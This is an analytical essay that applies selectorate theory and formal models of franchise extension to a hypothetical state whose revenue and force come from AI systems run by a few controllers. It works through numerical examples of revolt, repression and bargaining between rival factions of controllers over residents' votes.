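Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspect that supermajority systems are rare because members of the selectorate, who benefit from making the leader work harder, block attempts to raise the threshold that far. The designers of an automated state might choose a supermajority system anyway, since requiring 400 of 500 approvals looks like a precaution against tyranny.

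A much stronger precaution would be for the systems to stop obeying the incumbent as soon as her own support fell below 400, since any 101 controllers could then bring her down. By the 2002 paper's formula for this kind of rule, even her cheapest option, an oversized coalition of about 450, would cost roughly 2.4 times the country's revenue. No ruler could then hold office securely. How outsiders fared would depend on how often rulers changed and whether the systems kept the water and power running when nobody had enough support to command them.

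## Adding revolt, and revenue that needs no workers

Residents outside the selectorate have no power over the ruler in the 2002 model. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) makes them matter because they pay taxes on what they produce and can overthrow the regime.

### The budget and the condition for no revolt

The government in the 2009 model has two sources of money. Free resources, such as oil rents and foreign aid, arrive whether or not anyone works. Taxes depend on what residents produce, and they produce more when the government provides more public goods, because healthy and informed people work better than sick and isolated ones. The leader's budget is

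R + N × r × φ(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

R now stands for free resources alone, not total revenue as before. The tax rate is r, and φ(g) is the output of one resident when the government provides g units of public goods. The right side is the leader's costs, which are p for each unit of public goods plus z in private goods for each of her W supporters.

Public goods therefore raise revenue as well as costing money. But some of them, such as free speech, a free press and freedom of assembly, help people organize against the government. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these coordination goods in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. Someone who wants to join a demonstration in the next town cannot go if she never hears about it or has no way to get there.

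In each round the leader faces a revolutionary as well as the usual challenger. The revolutionary promises democracy, not necessarily sincerely, and offers rewards to half of all residents, none of them the leader's supporters. If the leader beats the challenger, this half of the population decides whether to rebel. The revolt succeeds with probability ρ(g), which rises with public goods, and each rebel pays a cost k whether it succeeds or fails. Let B be the value of success to a rebel, including everything he expects from the new regime later. If he stays at home, he gets the current public goods in every round, which are worth v(g)/(1 − d). Nobody rebels as long as

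ρ(g) × [B − v(g)/(1 − d)] ≤ k

More public goods make a revolt more likely to succeed but less worthwhile, because residents already have more of what they would be fighting for. The leader can therefore influence the threat of revolt. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, by contrast, opportunities to rebel arise from events outside the rulers' control.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith illustrate the model with a simulated country of 10,000 residents, all in the selectorate. Taxes bring in 5,000 × √g, a unit of public goods costs 200, free resources are 1,000 and rebelling costs 7. The revolutionary keeps his promise of democracy, which is probably the hardest case for the leader. The table shows the condition calculated from these settings.

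| Public goods (g) | Chance of success | Gain from success | Expected gain (cost: 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12% | 25.9 | 3.1 |
| 233 | 35% | 19.9 | 7.0 |
| 350 | 79% | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| 465 | 96% | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 550 | 99% | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Residents rebel only when public goods are between 233 and 465 units, because below that range they cannot organize and above it they have little to be angry about. A leader who thought only about her supporters would provide 233 units if she needed 39 supporters and 465 if she needed 662. Revolt therefore threatens leaders who need between 39 and 662 supporters.

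### Expansion and contraction

A leader in the danger zone can raise public goods to 465 units, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call expansion, or cut them to 233, which they call contraction. In the simulation, she prefers contraction if she needs 494 or fewer supporters and expansion if she needs more.

Contraction shrinks the economy, and the leader has to compensate her supporters with private goods for the public goods they lose. But contraction also makes them more loyal, because they have more to lose from exclusion under a new leader when most of their rewards are private. The compensation costs more as her coalition grows, and past 494 supporters it costs too much.

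Under the published settings, a leader with 200 supporters who faces no threat of revolt would provide 343 units of public goods and keep about 17,700 for herself. Under threat, she keeps about 18,900 if she contracts and only about 11,800 if she expands, so contracting leaves her richer than she would be without the threat. She could not do this without the threat because, in any single round, providing the 343 units would be a cheaper way to satisfy her supporters, and nobody would believe a promise to keep public goods scarce. Contraction leaves both her supporters and outsiders worse off.

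Contraction also weakens resistance to a purge. If she wanted to cut her coalition from 200 to 100 in the same settings, a supporter would normally need an 86% chance of keeping his place before he agreed. Under contraction he would need 79%, still far above an even chance. Outsiders would have no reason to object, since they would get 233 units either way.

Expanding the coalition can have the opposite effect. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that a leader with few supporters who buys off the masses serves two groups that want different things. Enlarging the coalition brings its demands closer to everyone else's, so the same public goods do more to satisfy both groups. If the simulated leader had to provide 465 units, she would keep about 10,900 with 39 supporters and about 11,800 with 200. Without the threat of revolt, the same enlargement would have reduced the amount she kept by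 about 5,000.

This is one of the few cases in selectorate theory where a ruler gains from a larger winning coalition (W), but the result is fragile. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that supporters and outsiders can also gain. In these settings, however, the existing supporters lose, and a leader with so few of them would rather shrink W anyway.

### Why free resources favor contraction

Censorship reduces the revenue of a leader who relies on taxes, because people who cannot travel, meet or find out prices produce less. Oil flows at much the same rate whether or not the newspapers are free, so a leader who relies on oil can silence people without losing much revenue.

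Free resources also make revolt more attractive, because the average resident gets little of the extra money under a leader with a small coalition and would benefit far more from it under a democratic government. The gain from a successful revolt therefore grows with R, and a leader who contracts has to cut public goods further to prevent one. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith prove that as R grows, the danger zone begins at a smaller coalition size. In their simulations, the zone usually also ends at a larger coalition size, and leaders prefer contraction across more of the zone. They find the same general pattern in cross-country data on oil and aid.

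In the published example free resources are only about 1% of revenue. Full automation would reverse the proportions.

### When machines supply the revenue

Several writers on AI have compared an automated state to a rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a state funded by the output of AI systems would depend less on its citizens' skills and productivity, and that one of the main drivers of democracy might disappear. *Position* (2026) warns that states taxing AI capital instead of workers would lose their incentive to look after people. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, whose citizens get free schooling and medical care, which shows that rulers with free revenue sometimes share it.

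The 2009 model shows more precisely which incentive would disappear. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith did not apply it to AI, so the consequences that follow are inferences from the model.

Taxes on work let some public goods pay for themselves. In the simulation, the hundredth unit costs 200 and brings in about 250 in extra taxes. Each unit up to about the 156th brings in more than it costs, so even a leader who cared only about money would provide that many. If machines produced the revenue and residents' work added nothing, every unit would cost money and bring in none.

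The next table compares the two cases, leaving revolt aside. In the last column, machines supply as much total revenue as the leader in the middle column collects.

| Supporters needed (W) | Public goods, revenue mostly from taxes on work | Public goods, same revenue from machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 194 | 4 |
| 200 | 343 | 105 |
| 5,000 | 611 | 577 |

When revenue no longer depends on workers, a ruler who needs the support of only ten people stops providing almost all public goods. She had supplied them mainly to keep the workforce productive, and outsiders benefited because they were the workforce. A ruler who needs the support of half the population barely changes her policy, because her supporters want public goods for their own sake.

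Machines need some public goods too. Data centers need a power grid and protection from floods, and companies that trade with each other may need courts. The ruler would still have a financial reason to provide these, but she would lose that reason for schools, vaccination and public transport unless enough people still did useful work.

Even a tax on AI companies would count as free revenue in this model, as long as the companies' output did not depend on what residents did. But the ruler would have to keep the owners content if they could move their data centers abroad. She would be bargaining with a small group, many of whom would probably already be AI controllers.

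### When revolt can still succeed

In this case, machines supply all the revenue, but a revolt could still bring down the government. The country has 10,000 residents, and the ruler needs the support of 200 of the 500 AI controllers. The simulation's other settings stay the same.

If that revenue is 100,000, the ruler provides 148 units of public goods. The expected gain from revolt is 2.4, well below the cost of 7, so nobody rebels and she can ignore the outsiders. If the revenue grows to 1 million, her supporters' own demand would lead her to provide 1,479 units. She would then have to respond to the outsiders, because people with that many public goods could easily organize and would still be getting far less than a democratic government could afford.

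| Situation | Public goods | Revenue the ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt cannot succeed | 1,479 | 41% |
| Revolt can succeed, ruler contracts | 102 | 35% |
| Revolt can succeed, ruler expands | 4,523 | 1% |

The leader would cut public goods, because silencing the residents would cost her only a modest share of revenue, while buying them off would take nearly everything she has. Outsiders would end up with fewer public goods than when the economy was a tenth of the size.

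The exact figures depend on some crude assumptions. The cost of rebelling stays at 7 however rich the country becomes, and the chance of success depends on the same curve as in the original simulation. The model also has only one kind of public good, so a ruler who restricts free speech has to cut clean water too, whereas a real ruler could close the newspapers and keep the water running. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that health measures depend much less on free resources than the political freedoms they studied do. It would be hasty to conclude from the table that outsiders in a rich automated state would be poor, but the ruler's incentive to stop them organizing does not depend on treating all public goods as one.

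A more doubtful assumption is that the rebels would inherit the machines in working order. The gain from revolt is so large because a new government could spend the whole million. If the controllers could lock the machines as they lost power, for example by destroying a secret key, the rebels might capture a country with no revenue. B would then be small, and few people would risk their lives for it. Controllers who could credibly threaten this would need less censorship, although they would also be threatening their own income.

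### When revolt cannot succeed

Automated police could make revolt hopeless. Machines do not desert or refuse to fire on protesters, and enough surveillance might stop a crowd from forming. In the model, ρ(g) is then zero at every level of public goods, so the condition for no revolt becomes 0 ≤ k, which is always true.

The ruler is then in the same position as in the 2002 model, where only her supporters and the challenger matter. She does not need to appease the outsiders or silence them, because they could publish and march freely without endangering her. In the table above, they would receive 1,479 units of public goods because 200 controllers wanted those goods. That is about fourteen times as much as under contraction but less than a third of what they would receive under expansion.

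Losing the power to revolt would therefore hurt outsiders most where the ruler would otherwise have expanded. The model suggests that in a rich automated state with a small coalition, she would not have expanded, and the power to revolt would bring outsiders mainly repression. But without that power, they would keep their freedoms only because those freedoms had become harmless, and the ruler would lose nothing she cared about by withdrawing them. She might do so out of vanity, or because the controllers could use the same freedoms to plot against her.

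A low chance of success would not be enough to put her in this position if the prize were large. With revenue of 1 million, a rebel could gain at most about 141, so he would stay at home whatever the ruler did if his chance of success were below about 5%. With revenue of 100 million, the chance would have to be below 0.5%. Automated force could also raise k, since machines could identify and punish every participant, and a high enough k would deter people even where success was fairly likely.

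### Threats from supporters and from the masses together

In the 2009 model, the leader's supporters take no part in putting down a revolt, and the revolt's chance of success depends only on how well the rebels can organize. In *Political Succession*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2017) combine revolts with coups and with shocks to the leader's health, the economy and government revenue. They find that a higher risk of removal by one route makes removal by the others more likely.

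The link between the risks is that supporters do the suppressing. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, give a simpler account of the logic. Suppression is bloody and unpleasant work, and supporters will do it only if they expect a long stream of rewards afterwards. If the leader has a probability h of living to the next period, an established supporter's chance of keeping his private goods is

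h + (1 − h) × (W/S)

A supporter of a sick ruler keeps his place if she lives, but may lose it under her successor if she dies. Suppose a ruler needs the support of 200 of 500 controllers. A supporter is sure of his place under a healthy ruler and has a 40% chance of one under a challenger. If the ruler has only an even chance of surviving, his chance of keeping his place falls to 70%, which halves her advantage over the challenger. The Shah of Iran was seriously ill in 1979, as was Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, and in both cases supporters did nothing and let the crowds win.

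In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2022 summary of the model, supporters can defend the leader, join the uprising or remove her themselves. Members of the ruling coalitions in Algeria and Sudan defused revolts in 2019 by removing Abdelaziz Bouteflika and Omar al-Bashir after weeks of mass protest. Egyptian generals let the 2011 uprising bring down Hosni Mubarak and took positions in the regime that followed.

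A leader who fears a revolt more than a coup does best to enlarge her coalition, while one who fears a coup more does best to purge it. If both are likely, she has to gamble, and her country's institutions may move in either direction. The 2022 hypotheses do not distinguish between leaders funded by taxes and leaders funded by oil, so the earlier finding that free revenue favors repression is still the better guide to an automated state.

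The combined model matters for automation because automated force would remove the threat of revolt but leave the threat that the people who control the machines will turn on the ruler. She would respond to that second threat with a purge. By inference, rulers of such a state would have a reason to shrink W, and a crowd with no chance against the machines would give them no reason to enlarge it.

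She would also face fewer coups. In *Three Roads to a Coup*, Smith distinguishes three reasons elites strike: they want to head off a revolution, the leader underpays them, or they expect a purge. He argues that unusually generous rewards can signal a coming purge, so overpaid supporters may also be dangerous. Controllers who had nothing to fear from the masses would have no revolution to head off, but they could still resent their pay or fear a purge.

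Outsiders could not take over the controllers' role by numbers alone. In Capozza's model in *When Coups Win*, a coup's success depends on arms, command and proximity to the ruler, and additional people contribute nothing. By this measure, one controller in the right place might decide a coup that ten million residents with no access to the systems could not affect.

The combined model leaves outsiders one opening, which is division among the people who control the robots. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite the strategist Edward Luttwak, who wrote in 1968 that modern automatic weapons could cut down any mob, however large and determined. Revolutions still succeeded after that because the people holding the weapons sometimes chose not to use them. With robots, only the controllers could make that choice. If one faction could switch off enough of the machines, the chance of a successful revolt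 would depend less on free speech than on how divided the controllers were, and a faction that expected to lose to its rivals might prefer to let the revolt succeed.

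## Models in which rival elites extend the vote, and the conditions they imply

A faction that expected to lose to its rivals could also seek support from new voters by backing a franchise extension, which means giving the vote to people who did not have it. Two well-known ideas in political science give opposite impressions of how likely a faction is to do this.

William Riker argued in 1962 that people who compete for a fixed prize form coalitions just large enough to win, because every extra member takes a share. Suppose the three largest parties in a hundred-seat parliament hold 40, 26 and 25 seats. The two smaller parties can govern together with 51 seats, and each will have more influence than it would in a coalition with the largest party. Leaders who are unsure how their members will vote may want a few extra members. But even a ruler who is unsure of her support has no reason to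 share the prize with millions of people who can't help her win.

In 1960, E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a fight in front of a crowd that can decide the outcome by joining in. The winning side wants to keep the fight private, while the losing side wants the onlookers to take part.

Both ideas could be right, since winners may want a small group while losers want a larger one. But the losing side in Schattschneider's account gains only if the outsiders it brings in can help it fight. If they supply neither labor nor soldiers, including them may change nothing. Economists have built several formal models of franchise extension, which differ in what the new voters contribute.

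### Votes conceded under threat

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, describe a rich elite that governs a poor majority. In some rounds, the poor can overthrow the elite and seize the country's capital, though a revolt destroys part of it. The elite can pay the poor transfers or give them the vote. If the poor get the vote, they set taxes from then on.

Transfers cost the elite less than extending the vote, but the poor know that the elite will stop paying once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes future payments credible because it lets the poor tax the rich even when there is no danger.

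Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor person gets 10 per round without transfers and 20 with the largest transfer the elite can make. A successful revolt would bring him 15 per round. If the discount factor is 0.9, transfers alone can prevent revolt only if the chance to revolt comes in at least 44% of rounds. If it comes less often, he expects too many rounds without transfers, and the elite eventually has to extend the vote. A frequent threat therefore makes the elite less likely to extend the vote, because it makes future transfers believable.

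Acemoglu and Robinson later revised the proposition behind this result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). Under the original proposition, the elite extends the vote at the first threat whenever threats are too rare for transfers to work. But poor people who expect the vote at the next crisis may accept transfers in this one. In the example, the elite is sure to extend the vote at once only if threats come in fewer than about 7% of rounds.

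If revolt is hopeless, the elite in this model pay no transfers and never extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote back, arguing that it is hard to exclude people once they have formed parties. Controllers whose machines counted the ballots and policed the streets might find it easy to exclude them.

*Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of the suffrage, links revolutionary threats with extending the vote to poorer classes, but electoral considerations with extending it to women.

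### Elites that want public goods

Lizzeri and Persico (2004) show in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that an elite can want more voters even when it has nothing to fear from them. In their simplest example, half of the citizens can vote, and two parties compete for their support. Every citizen has one unit of money. A party can promise to collect all the money and either give it to chosen voters or spend it on a public good that every citizen values at some amount between 2 and 4, taken here to be 3.

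The first party promises the public good. The second party responds by promising slightly more than 3 units each to just under a third of the population. All of these people can vote, and they make up almost two-thirds of the electorate, so the second party wins. The rest of the elite gets nothing. If everyone could vote, the same people would be less than a third of the electorate, so the second party would also have to promise the public good. Every member of the elite would then get 3 units. Those who had been getting nothing would be much better off, and the others would lose only a trivial amount.

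In Lizzeri and Persico's full model, voters differ in how readily they switch parties. Parties offer transfers to those who switch easily, and other members of the elite may get none. These neglected members gain when a larger electorate pushes the parties toward public goods. If public goods are valuable enough, the neglected members are a majority of the elite and favor extending the vote. If there is only money to divide, the whole elite opposes extending it.

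Even then, the parties have little reason to propose reform, because the people who would gain from it seldom switch parties. A referendum makes reform easier, since voters can support it without supporting the party that suggested it. If reform comes only as part of a party's program, voters must also be patient enough to put its long-run benefits above party loyalty.

In Lizzeri and Persico's model, the outsiders contribute no labor or force, only votes that the parties have to respect. The mechanism could therefore survive automation, but it works badly when the elite is tiny. In the example, the public good has to be worth more than 2 because the voters could otherwise take 2 units of money each. If the voters were 500 AI controllers among ten million residents, they could take 20,000 units each, so the public good would have to be worth more than 20,000 times what each resident paid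 for it. Very few goods would meet that condition, though protection from a pandemic that no private precaution could keep out might.

This is an inference from the model, and it is much less encouraging than the earlier calculation, in which 200 controllers gained from a mass coalition largely because their ruler had been keeping nearly all the revenue. The parties in Lizzeri and Persico's model keep nothing, so the elite has no such surplus to recover.

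### Outsiders who share a faction's interests

*Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* (Llavador and Oxoby, 2004) divides the elite into landlords and capitalists, each with their own party. Capitalists want a tax that pays for industrial development because it raises their profits, and industrial workers want it because it raises their wages. Landlords want no tax, and farm workers want a lower tax than industrial workers do, or none.

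The party in office decides how much a worker must earn to vote. Both parties then adopt the tax rate that the median voter wants, and each has an even chance of winning. A party therefore extends the vote because new voters can move the median toward the policy it prefers, not to win more elections.

Suppose there are 30 landlords and 20 capitalists, and only they can vote. The landlords are a majority, so there is no tax. If the capitalist party is in office, it will give the vote to 30 industrial workers, which makes the median capitalist the median voter. The party will oppose any further extension, because more workers voting would push the tax higher than the capitalists want.

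The landlord party always supports either limiting the vote to the elite or giving it to everyone. Suppose 20 landlords oppose the tax and 30 capitalists support it, so the elite alone would vote for it. If 100 farm workers also oppose the tax and 40 industrial workers support it, universal suffrage gives the landlords a majority of 120 to 70.

This model depends on wages, which would disappear if machines did all the work. But outsiders could still care about policy without working. For example, one faction of controllers might want to build data centers close to towns while another wanted them elsewhere, and residents who disliked the noise could decide the vote. Llavador and Oxoby allow for motives of this kind when they mention peasants who sided with landlords out of religious belief or loyalty to a king.

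The rule that both elite groups keep their own votes and accept the result would be harder to preserve. Llavador and Oxoby point out that, without a guaranteed vote for both groups, rich landlords could stage a coup, take the vote from the capitalists and abolish the tax. Controllers who could cancel their rivals' access would have the same option, and it might be easier than winning over outsiders.

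Acemoglu and Robinson sketch a related model in which a middle class with only temporary power gives the vote to the poor, although they doubt that it explains much of the history. Suppose the middle class is in power 40% of the time, and that if it extends the vote, it will be in power 30% of the time and the poor another 30%. The middle class gives up some power, but a government that wants to tax the rich will now be in office 60% of the time instead of 40%.

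The middle class has to be poorer than the average citizen, or it would lose from the taxes that the poor want. This condition would probably fail for AI controllers. Even the poorest faction among 500 controllers would likely be far richer than the average resident of a country of ten million, so it would lose more than it gained from an alliance with the residents over money, and would need some other reason to ally with them.

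### Gradual extension, and outsiders who contribute nothing

In most of these models, the elite extends the vote in a single step. *Dynamic Enfranchisement* (Jack and Lagunoff, 2003) models a gradual extension. In each round, the median member of the current electorate chooses a policy and decides who can vote in the next round. All citizens also make private decisions, such as how hard to work, how much to save, or whether to join an uprising.

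Suppose the median voter would like a tax rate of 50%, but people would work much harder if they expected 30%. He cannot credibly promise 30%, because once they had done the work he would want to raise the rate. But he can enlarge the electorate so that the next median voter wants a lower rate. He gains from the extra work but loses some control over policy. He also has to consider that the next median voter may extend the vote further.

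Jack and Lagunoff prove that, under fairly technical conditions, the median voter extends the vote if and only if citizens' private decisions benefit him on balance. The size of the extension depends on the size of the benefit. Their result covers revolt as well as work, because the median voter also benefits when people stop preparing an uprising.

In *Dynamic Stability and Reform of Political Institutions*, Lagunoff (2005) gives a broader result that bears directly on automation. He calls private decisions inessential if the government could always do at least as well through its own decisions. If private decisions are inessential and the preferences of those in charge stay the same over time, the political rules never change, because those who already make the decisions have no reason to hand them to someone with different preferences.

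Residents of a fully automated state would nearly fit this description. The government would not need their work, savings or military service, and they could not threaten it. By inference from Lagunoff's theorem, a secure and united group of controllers would never give them the vote.

The theorem would not apply to rival factions that took turns in power, because the preferences of whoever controlled the state would no longer be the same in every round. But the factions would not necessarily extend the vote. In one of Lagunoff's examples, ownership of land passes from person to person, so the median voter is a different individual in each round. When one of them gets his turn, he makes himself permanent dictator. A faction about to lose power would also have a reason to change the rules while it still could, and it might prefer to restrict the vote rather than extend it.

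### Newcomers who could turn on their sponsors

People who gain a say may later use it against those who admitted them. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) sets out an early version of the expulsion model described above. In this model, three people can form a lasting coalition but two almost never can, because the stronger member can expel the weaker one unless they are equally strong.

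By inference, two unequal factions of AI controllers could not safely share power, and the weaker one might want a third group present for protection. But residents could protect it only if they had power of their own. Without that power, the factions could drop them whenever they liked.

A later paper by the same economists, *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), explains that people may reject a beneficial change because they fear the further changes it will bring. A faction might gain from giving residents a small say, but refuse because the residents could use it to get a larger one. If automation leaves residents with no power apart from their votes, the controllers can more easily reverse the concession, which makes it less frightening to them and less valuable to residents.

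### Seven controllers

The following example, which is not from the literature, applies these mechanisms to a losing faction. Seven controllers direct a country's AI systems, and the systems obey any four who agree. Each round, four allied controllers divide a prize of 100 units, taking 25 each, and the other three get nothing.

The three cannot give residents an effective vote by themselves. They can hold an election, but the systems will still obey the four. Changing this rule takes four votes, and any member of the ruling faction who voted for the change would give up their own income.

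Sharing their own power would not help the three either. If one of them let the residents decide how he used his vote, the four would still have four of the seven votes. Residents who have no power of their own do not strengthen the losing side, however many of them there are.

Perhaps each controller could create new votes by adding users to the system. Jack and Lagunoff mention a model by Barberà, Maschler and Shalev in which any member of a society can invite an outsider without asking the others. The three could then each add a friend and have six votes, but the four could do the same and have eight. Both factions would choose people they trusted, so this race would give votes to a few clients and not to residents in general.

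It would be much simpler for the three to win over one of the four. If they offer that member 26 units, they can keep 74, or almost 25 each. The rest of the four might respond with a better offer, and the bargaining might never settle. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle criticized Riker's theory on similar grounds, arguing that minimal coalitions are unstable. But as long as the four might split, the three don't need outsiders.

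### How matched bids eat up the prize

Now suppose the four will not split, and an old constitution, which the AI systems enforce, gives two extra votes to whichever faction wins an election among the residents. Ruling now takes five of nine votes, so neither faction can rule alone, but either can rule with the residents' support.

If the residents supported the three without asking for anything, the three would get 33 units each. If they asked for 40 in return, the three would still get 20 each. But the four stand to lose everything, so they will make an offer too. Each faction will outbid the other as long as there is anything left to win, so in the limit the residents get all 100 units.

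| Outcome | Each of the four | Each of the three | All residents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' votes do not count | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Residents support the three for nothing | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Residents support the three for 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Both factions bid to the limit | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The factions make a pact and split the prize evenly | 12.5 | 16.7 | 0 |
| All groups share the prize by number of votes | 11.1 | 11.1 | 22.2 |

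When bidding goes to the limit, the three end up with nothing, as they did when they were shut out. If they expect this, they have no financial reason to want the residents' votes to count. This outcome is best for outsiders, but it also gives controllers the least reason to let them in.

Three things could leave the losing faction with a gain. One is that residents might prefer it. If its policies were worth an extra 12 units to them, it could win with a bid of 88 and keep 4 units per member.

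The factions might also bid with public goods, which controllers enjoy too. If 100 units of public goods were worth 5 to each controller, the three would prefer an open vote to getting nothing, but the four would still prefer their 25. If the same goods were worth 30 to each, all seven controllers would gain from an open vote, which is Lizzeri and Persico's argument on a small scale.

The three might also want protection, because with the residents shut out, the four could expel them from the systems. If each group acts as a single player, with four, three and two votes, then by the logic of Acemoglu and colleagues all three groups can last together, because the weaker of any two would refuse to expel the third for fear of being next. If the groups shared the prize in proportion to their votes, each of the three controllers would get 11 units and keep his place.

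A member of the three could still worry that the four, if they lost power, would offer the residents six more votes in return for their support. The four and the residents would together have the six votes out of nine needed to pass this change. After the change, the residents would have eight votes out of fifteen and would need neither faction. If the three thought this likely, they might prefer to keep the residents out from the start.

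### Conditions for bidding to restart

A short calculation shows when a faction should seek outsiders' support. Let p be its chance of winning without them and p′ its chance with them. R now stands for the prize, and c for what the faction has promised outsiders if it wins. L is whatever it would lose in a defeat apart from the prize, such as its access to the systems. Seeking their support pays if

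(p′ − p) × (R + L) > p′ × c

The left side is the improvement in the faction's chance of winning multiplied by what is at stake, and the right side is the expected cost of the promise. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units and defeat costs nothing beyond losing the prize. A faction whose chance would rise from 45% to 55% with outsiders' support should promise them at most 18 units. If defeat would also cost it 50 units, it could promise up to 27. Without that extra cost, a faction whose chance would rise from 10% to 90% could promise up to 89.

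If its rival matches the promise, p′ falls back to p and the left side becomes zero. The faction has to keep bidding, because its chances would get much worse if it stopped. Factions can therefore compete for residents' votes even though all of them would be richer if those votes did not count.

These are the conditions that the models and the example imply:

| Condition | What happens without it | Status |
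|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' choice affects who wins | There is nothing to bid for | Necessary |
| The factions are near balance | Outsiders need more votes to change the result | Only helps |
| No cheaper ally exists | Factions buy defectors or make a pact with each other | Necessary |
| Promises hold after victory | Outsiders ignore every offer except payment in advance | Necessary for promises |
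| Inclusion costs less than defeat | No faction chooses to seek outsiders' support | Necessary |

Residents can put either faction in power if they have more votes than the gap between the factions. When the factions have four and three votes, residents need two. With only one, they could bring the smaller faction to a tie but not a win. If the factions had five and two votes, residents would need four. The factions therefore don't have to be evenly matched, but residents need fewer votes to decide the outcome when they are close.

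A vote can also count in an election without affecting policy. In the model in *The political class and redistributive policies* (Corvalan, Querubin and Vicente, 2017), extending the suffrage does not change government spending as long as stricter rules limit who can hold office, because voters can then choose only between members of the elite. This suggests that residents of the automated state might need to be able to choose controllers from outside the existing factions, as well as choose between factions.

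This condition is the hardest for a losing faction to meet, because the faction usually cannot meet it alone. In an automated state, outsiders' power would have to come from how the systems were built or from something residents already owned, such as the enforceable share of computing power that some writers on AI have proposed.

The option of hiring other controllers limits what residents can get. Suppose now that members of the four in the nine-vote country are willing to defect. If the four promised the residents 60 units, they would keep only 10 each. The three could then hire two of them for slightly more than 20 in total, which is far cheaper than outbidding the 60. Higher bids for residents leave controllers with less, which makes them cheaper to hire. Hiring two controllers costs as much as matching the residents' offer when residents get a third of the prize, so residents could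 not expect much more than that.

The factions can also avoid bidding by making a pact, which would give the four 12.5 units each and the three 16.7 each. Both factions would do better than if they bid to the limit. But once the three had helped to shut the residents out, the four would have the votes to break the pact.

If a faction wins after promising residents 40 units, it will want to keep the money. Its promise is still at least partly believable if residents can vote again in the next round, because they can punish it by switching sides. If the winner can cancel their votes, residents have no reason to believe the promise. Paying in advance avoids the problem, but a faction out of power may have nothing to pay with.

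Extending the vote to residents is more attractive to the losing faction when promises are weakly enforced, because the faction can hope to win with a promise and then break it. Strong enforcement makes the vote worth more to residents but leaves less for the controllers. A faction that sincerely wanted residents' support would have to accept limits it would later regret.

A faction deciding whether to extend the vote compares the result with what its rivals would otherwise do to it. If losing only means a smaller share of the prize, the faction can wait for the next round, but if it means permanent expulsion or prison, even an open vote that leaves the faction with nothing may be an improvement. Fear of a purge could therefore do more than greed to get outsiders the vote. But a faction in that much danger might lack the time or the votes to change the rules.

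### Keeping a vote that already counts

The conditions are easier to meet if residents already have an effective vote when automation arrives, because nobody has to be persuaded to create it and it survives unless the factions agree to abolish it.

In the nine-vote country, abolition takes five votes, so the two factions would have to cooperate. The faction of four would gain, because its members could go back to 25 units each. But the faction of three would lose the only group that keeps the four from ruling alone, and should refuse without a guarantee of its future share. Rival controllers might therefore protect a vote they would never have introduced. This inference from the example depends on the factions staying separate and the systems continuing to obey the result.

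It also depends on the factions not trusting each other. AI systems that nobody could reprogram, which earlier seemed to offer a challenger a way to keep his promises, could also make promises to residents believable. But the four could use the same systems to guarantee the three a permanent share, and the three would then have no reason to defend the residents' votes.

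## What experiments and cross-country data show

Selectorate theory is hard to test because governments don't publish how many supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. Researchers can set that number in a laboratory experiment, where participants have little at stake, or estimate it from a country's institutions, though the estimate may be badly wrong.

### Coalitions in the laboratory

Bausch (2015) ran an experiment in which some leaders needed a small winning coalition and others a large one. Citizens who supported a small-coalition leader received more private goods in later rounds than citizens who had not. Supporting a large-coalition leader brought no such advantage. Bausch concludes that only leaders who need few supporters can target individuals and hold a coalition together over time.

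Leaders in the experiment rewarded past support, which fits the theory's account of loyalty but not the 2002 model's assumption that a new leader chooses his coalition by affinity, regardless of who put him in power. If newly installed leaders also reward past support, a challenger's promises are somewhat more believable than the model assumes, and an incumbent has to spend more to match them.

Small-coalition leaders also increased their own payoffs as the experiment went on. Bausch takes this as a sign that they narrow their coalitions once they have consolidated power. Suppose a leader has 60 units and needs three supporters. If she is unsure whom she can rely on, she might pay five people 8 units each and keep 20. Once three of them have proved loyal, she can drop the other two and keep 36.

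Leaders' rising payoffs are only indirect evidence that they drop supporters, because a leader would also earn more if she kept everyone and paid them less. Either way, a resident whose support a faction of AI controllers wanted could infer that a new ruler's early generosity would probably not last. Residents might also be in a weaker position than the people Bausch studied. Any citizen in the experiment could support the leader, so even those who received little belonged to the selectorate.

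### Measuring the winning coalition

For their cross-country tests, the theorists built an index of W mainly from Polity, a data set that codes countries' political institutions year by year. As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe it, a country gets one point for each of four features:

- The government is not military.
- The chief executive did not inherit the office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
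- Recruitment to the office is open.
- Political parties compete.

Dividing the total by four gives a score between 0 and 1. The index of the selectorate (S) is 0 if a country has no legislature, 0.5 if legislators inherit their seats or are appointed, and 1 if voters elect them.

The indexes of W and S don't measure the number of people in the winning coalition or the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith calculate that a directly elected president needs the support of half the selectorate, while a British-style prime minister needs only a quarter, because half the voters in half the districts are enough. Yet both systems would normally score 1 for W. The index of S records how a country chooses its legislature but not whether the legislature has any power, so it measures the nominal selectorate more closely than the real one.

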